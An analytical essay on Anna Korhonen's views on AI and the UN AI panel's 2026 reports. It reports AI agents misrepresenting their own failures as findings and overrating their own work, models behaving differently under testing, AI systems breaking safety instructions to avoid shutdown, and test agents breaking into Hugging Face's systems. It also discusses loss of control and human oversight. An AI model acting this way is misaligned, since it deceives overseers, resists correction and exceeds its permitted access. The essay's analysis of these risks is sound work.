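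In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Korhonen and her co-authors deal with judgment of a limited kind. Developers often ask one language model to judge which of two texts is better, and the verdicts suffer from biases. Maiya and colleagues read the preference from the model's internal states instead of asking for it. They give the model a pair of prompts that contrast the two possible verdicts, record the vector of internal activity for each, and subtract one from the other. A linear probe then multiplies each entry of the difference d by a weight and adds up the results:

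score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

The sign of the score indicates which of the two texts is preferred. One version of the method learns the weights from examples with known answers, and another finds them without such examples.

The team tested this on models from four families and on six datasets covering text quality and common sense. Both versions beat the ordinary method of asking the model, with a similar amount of computation. They also kept working when the subject matter changed, and in some cases they beat models further trained as judges on the same amount of data. The method does not borrow from human cognition. If anything, the result fits poorly with Korhonen's diagnosis, because it suggests that models sometimes contain better judgments than the ones they output, and that the problem in those cases is extracting them.

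*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) is a better match for her article because an idea about human learning shaped the training, as human-inspired AI is supposed to do. Psychologists use "cultural learning" for the way people pick up a group's norms by taking part in its life and working out what others intend. Liu and colleagues imitated this by having language models role-play social situations adapted to a particular culture, then training models on the conversations. Training brought several types of model closer to the answers people from that culture had given in the World Values Survey, an international poll. The gain was in how well the models reflect people's values, so the paper supports the claim about usefulness more than the one about capability. The team calls its results early evidence.

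Korhonen has also co-written a small counterexample to Sutton. In *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (Fytas, Breger and colleagues, 2024), the researchers wrote rules for extracting findings from chest X-ray reports and used them to guide a language model over several rounds of prompting. The combination did better than both the rules alone and GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. But the rules capture expertise about medical reports and have little to do with how people think. *The Bitter Lesson* also allows for such early gains, so a fair test would repeat the experiment with a model from late 2026.

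### Judgment on open-ended work

Of the limits Korhonen lists, judgment is best supported by recent evidence. Judgment here means deciding what matters, or when a piece of work is good enough, in cases where no program can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI tested it by giving models the work of its own staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

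Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that graders found the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, whereas a careful junior researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

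Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best result rose from 65% to 82% in less than a month. Two Claude models also matched a human contractor at analysing a data centre.

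Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study all three worked on, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and search the web by itself. The agent had six days and $3,000 of credit for running the model. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

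The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the human researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both stopped with more than half their credit unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. A repeat of one of them with a different model had nearly all the same problems.

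*Into the Unknown* (2026) reported a similar outcome from a larger test. Nine agents attempted open research problems from 15 papers, and none of their 135 submissions was valid. The newest models were more reliable on checks of research integrity, such as whether they reported baseline results correctly. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the agents did not pass every check on any paper.

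These studies show that judgment on open-ended work was still well below a professional standard in late 2026. They are weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Showing that would take repeated measurements on both kinds of task, and Epoch's two rounds suggest rapid improvement on the open-ended kind. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who studies the use of AI, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) saw creativity and judgment in a video that Claude Fable 5.2 made from a single request. He still thinks AI is well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

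Korhonen was therefore right that AI's judgment is limited, but the evidence does not favour her explanation. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study mostly made mistakes about experiments, and few of their errors came from misunderstanding people. Kapoor and colleagues' distinction suggests a simpler cause. Developers can reward a model millions of times for a correct proof or a working program, but only an expert can tell it that a research question is dull, and experts are slow and expensive. On this explanation, models would need many more expert judgments to learn from. That would give people a more central role in AI, as Korhonen wants, but mainly as teachers and examiners, and developers would not need a theory of how people think.

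## Trust, regulation and the UN panel, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Korhonen's doubts about AI's abilities also shaped her view of its dangers. In the column that Woodward wrote up, she sees no technical basis for the hype about AI taking over and thinks other risks are "of more pressing concern". AI could perpetuate global inequalities and threaten privacy and security, and people could use it for fraud, toxic language, fake media and misinformation. She does acknowledge a fear that people will "create another entity who can turn against us".

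Her concern about inequality follows directly from what she thinks AI does badly, since a program that works poorly in most languages gives most of the world worse service. Her dismissal of takeover follows less directly, because ChatGPT's weaknesses in early 2023 were a good reason to think it would not take over but were little guide to its successors. She ranks takeover below the other risks only as a "current" risk, so a reader could accept her ranking and still expect loss of control to matter more later.

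In the column, Korhonen calls for urgent regulation. She wants a "responsible ecosystem" for the people who create and use AI, but she names no law, regulator or rule. She might want governments to license developers, make them liable for harm, or only require them to publish their safety tests.

In her 2025 article, Korhonen presents policymakers as partners who can help researchers find out what people need, and does not call for regulation. She mentions growing concerns about bias, misinformation, safety and job losses, and asks for AI that is "trustworthy, inclusive, and accessible". She does not define "trustworthy". The word usually means deserving trust, which is different from being trusted, since a chatbot can be popular and confident but often wrong.

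### Her appointment to the UN panel

On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed Korhonen and 39 other experts to three-year terms on its scientific panel on AI. They serve in a personal capacity. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe.

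Korhonen said in a statement published by her employer, the University of Cambridge, that the appointment "aligns closely with my research on developing responsible, human-centred AI" and on applying it to sustainable development. She did not mention takeover or regulation in the three-sentence statement.

The panel's annual reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. Its members can therefore assess how well regulation works, but they are less free to demand it than Korhonen was in a magazine.

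### The report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

The report reflects a broad consensus, and its sentences are not Korhonen's personal statements. In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The report does not identify who wrote each part or who disagreed with what.

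Her own research appears most clearly in the passages on language. The panel repeatedly cites *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), a paper she wrote with Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and others. From it, the panel takes the estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have the social and digital foundations needed for AI to include them properly. Most of these still lack good AI tools. Citing other studies, the panel adds that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing.

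The report's example is Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In machine translations, "smallpox" has become "syphilis", and patients who had received intravenous antibiotics were told that they had received insecticides. A patient who cannot read the original cannot notice such errors, which connects the column's concern about inequality with the 2025 article's call for trustworthy systems.

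### Fluent text and factual text

The panel's explanation of why language models get facts wrong starts with next-token prediction. According to the panel's report, training teaches a model templates, which are roughly sentences it has seen, and transformations that turn one sentence into many others, such as changing the subject or tense, adding detail, paraphrasing, translating or imitating a style. The model produces new sentences by applying these transformations to templates.

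Most of these transformations keep a sentence fluent, but far fewer keep it true. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the factuality gap. If a model changes the name in a true statement about a person, the sentence stays grammatical but may well become false.

A made-up example shows how often a fluent sentence can be false. The template "___ won the Nobel Prize in Physics in ___" can be filled in 2,000 ways using 20 physicists who each won once and 100 possible years. All 2,000 sentences are good English, but only 20 are true. A program that had learned only the form of the sentence would be right 1% of the time, and its false sentences would read exactly like its true ones.

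Real models do much better than this because they also learn which years go with which names. The factuality gap therefore does not limit how accurate a model can become, but it explains why well-written text is weak evidence of accuracy. The report gives no general figure for how often current models are wrong. The account comes from *The Fiction Machine* (2025), an article by Léon Bottou and the panel member Bernhard Schölkopf, and is not Korhonen's own theory of language models.

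#### Why people trust it too much

The panel writes that users often take confident wording as a sign that a text is reliable. This is reasonable with people, since someone who can discuss kidney disease fluently has usually studied it. But a language model can write just as fluently when its facts are wrong.

How much this matters depends on the task. The report's example is healthcare, where a general-purpose model can save time by tidying a doctor's notes. But people also ask such models about their symptoms, where a mistake could do serious harm. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness.

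Better design can reduce the problem. The panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, some of whom practised mathematics with AI. An ordinary chat interface raised their practice scores by 48%, and a version that gave guided hints raised them by 127%. In a later test, students who had used the ordinary interface underperformed, but the version with hints reduced this harm. The panel calls the effect an "illusion of competence", in which the students' work improved but they had not learned to do it themselves.

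This is good evidence for Korhonen's view that developers should design AI around people and test it where people use it. It also gives "trustworthy" a more definite meaning, because the panel argues that evaluators should test the deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, instead of the model alone. By that standard, a very accurate AI tutor would still fail if its pupils stopped thinking for themselves.

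### Remaining limits and benchmark scores

The panel names five limits that remained in mid-2026:

- reliability
- strong performance across human languages and cultures
- interaction with physical systems
- complex projects or ones with many steps
- factual output

The five items on the panel's list are all things researchers can measure and developers can improve. The list does not include consciousness, empathy or creativity, which are prominent in the column.

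The report also contains scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare systems. These scores had risen very quickly by spring 2026.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier best score | Best score in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 36% in 2023 | about 95% |
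| FrontierMath | Mathematical reasoning | 19% in January 2025 | 88% in 2026 |

The panel gives several reasons to be cautious about such scores. A model may have memorised answers that were in its training data. A test on which the best models score 95% can hardly distinguish a very good model from a better one. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The scores were also soon out of date. In November, the volunteers who maintain Lean certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a much stronger demonstration of mathematical ability than 88% on FrontierMath.

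The report measures agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. One study found that this length doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, an agent that could handle tasks that take a person four hours would need about 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months, to handle tasks that take a 40-hour working week. The trend is based on certain software tasks, so it is weaker evidence about projects whose success is hard to check.

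### Where to put human judgment

The panel warns that a human reviewer who checks the work of unreliable AI "does not automatically improve outcomes", whether the reviewer comes in at the end or at every step. It cites *Designing meaningful human oversight in AI* (2026), by Zhu, Lu and colleagues, but does not explain the reasons in detail.

One likely reason is the overtrust described above, since a reviewer who takes fluency for accuracy will approve fluent mistakes. Another is that reviewers make mistakes of their own. Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

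e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose that 5 outputs in 100 are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects 40% of the errors but introduces errors into 3% of the correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 2 outputs and spoils about 3, so errors increase. If 20 had been wrong, the same reviewer would have fixed 8 and spoiled between 2 and 3. Review of this quality therefore reduces errors when the AI fails often, but adds them when it rarely fails. The formula counts all errors equally, though, and a hospital might sensibly accept several spoiled letters to prevent one fatal dose.

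The panel would assign people particularly to tasks that involve high uncertainty, depend heavily on context or ethical judgment, or can't yet be verified automatically. This fits the evidence from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues that models are weakest on open-ended work, and Korhonen's 2025 claim that AI's judgment is limited. The panel also wants explicit criteria for when agents must defer to a person, and a record linking each generated claim to its evidence so that the person can check it.

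### Rules that nobody measures

The report's section on management, governance and reliability is mostly about measurement. Policymakers face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and find it too late to intervene.

More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from binding laws to technical standards and companies' voluntary promises. The panel finds them fragmented and concentrated at the level of companies, and few include a way to tell whether they work. Some have no measures at all, and others measure only inputs. For example, a bank might report how many staff had taken an AI ethics course without checking whether its lending software still wrongly rejected applicants.

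Independent checking is also weak. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess rigorously. It also notes that nobody has yet made human oversight a measurable requirement, with definite expectations about when a person must intervene, whether they can reverse an agent's actions, and who is accountable.

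In her 2023 column calling for regulation, Korhonen wrote as though the main problem was that rules were missing. But according to the panel's report, which she put her name to, many rules exist and hardly anyone knows which of them work. The panel thinks a balanced approach would combine binding law with softer measures. In its passage on chatbots and persuasion, it goes further and says companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is close to what Korhonen asked for, though still far from a draft law.

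### The report and the column compared

Korhonen wrote in the column that ChatGPT was "only repeating back knowledge". This wording contradicts the panel's view, in its report, that learned transformations let models produce new outputs. The contradiction is limited, because a new sentence need not contain new knowledge. "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1950" might be a new sentence, but it is false. The panel's account of templates and transformations explains how models produce new text, but leaves open whether they can discover anything.

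The difference over loss of control is larger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act. Agents have already violated instructions, and in laboratory tests AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Developers use AI to write much of their code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. The panel thinks this makes loss of control more likely, because systems that "might eventually outsmart humans" are harder to control. The column's headline was a call to dismiss this possibility.

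The two texts differ partly because of when they were written. The ChatGPT of early 2023 answered questions, while the agents of 2026 browse the web, run programs and direct other agents. The texts also concern somewhat different events. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop is out of control in a limited sense, but it would have to do far more to take over from humanity. The report does not predict a takeover, and it discusses at length the risks that Korhonen put first, such as surveillance and the concentration of AI in a few countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

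#### The September brief and its critics

The panel returned to loss of control on 21 September, in a brief about AI agents that OpenAI was testing when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations' summary of the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

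Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would put more weight on companies' legal liability, a well-tested way of dealing with careless firms. They have a point, since the panel's own immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But liability and alignment are compatible concerns. Even if a court makes a company pay damages for a break-in, the company still needs to know why its agents attempted one and how to train them not to.

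#### What her membership implies about her own view

None of this shows that Korhonen has changed her mind about takeover. She may have, or she may disagree with the panel on this point, as its disclaimer allows. She could also consistently think that people may lose control of particular agents but that a takeover of the human race remains far-fetched. The UN offered interviews with panel members at the July launch and in Geneva, but the panel's comments in the United Nations (2026) press release came from Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, not from Korhonen. Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.
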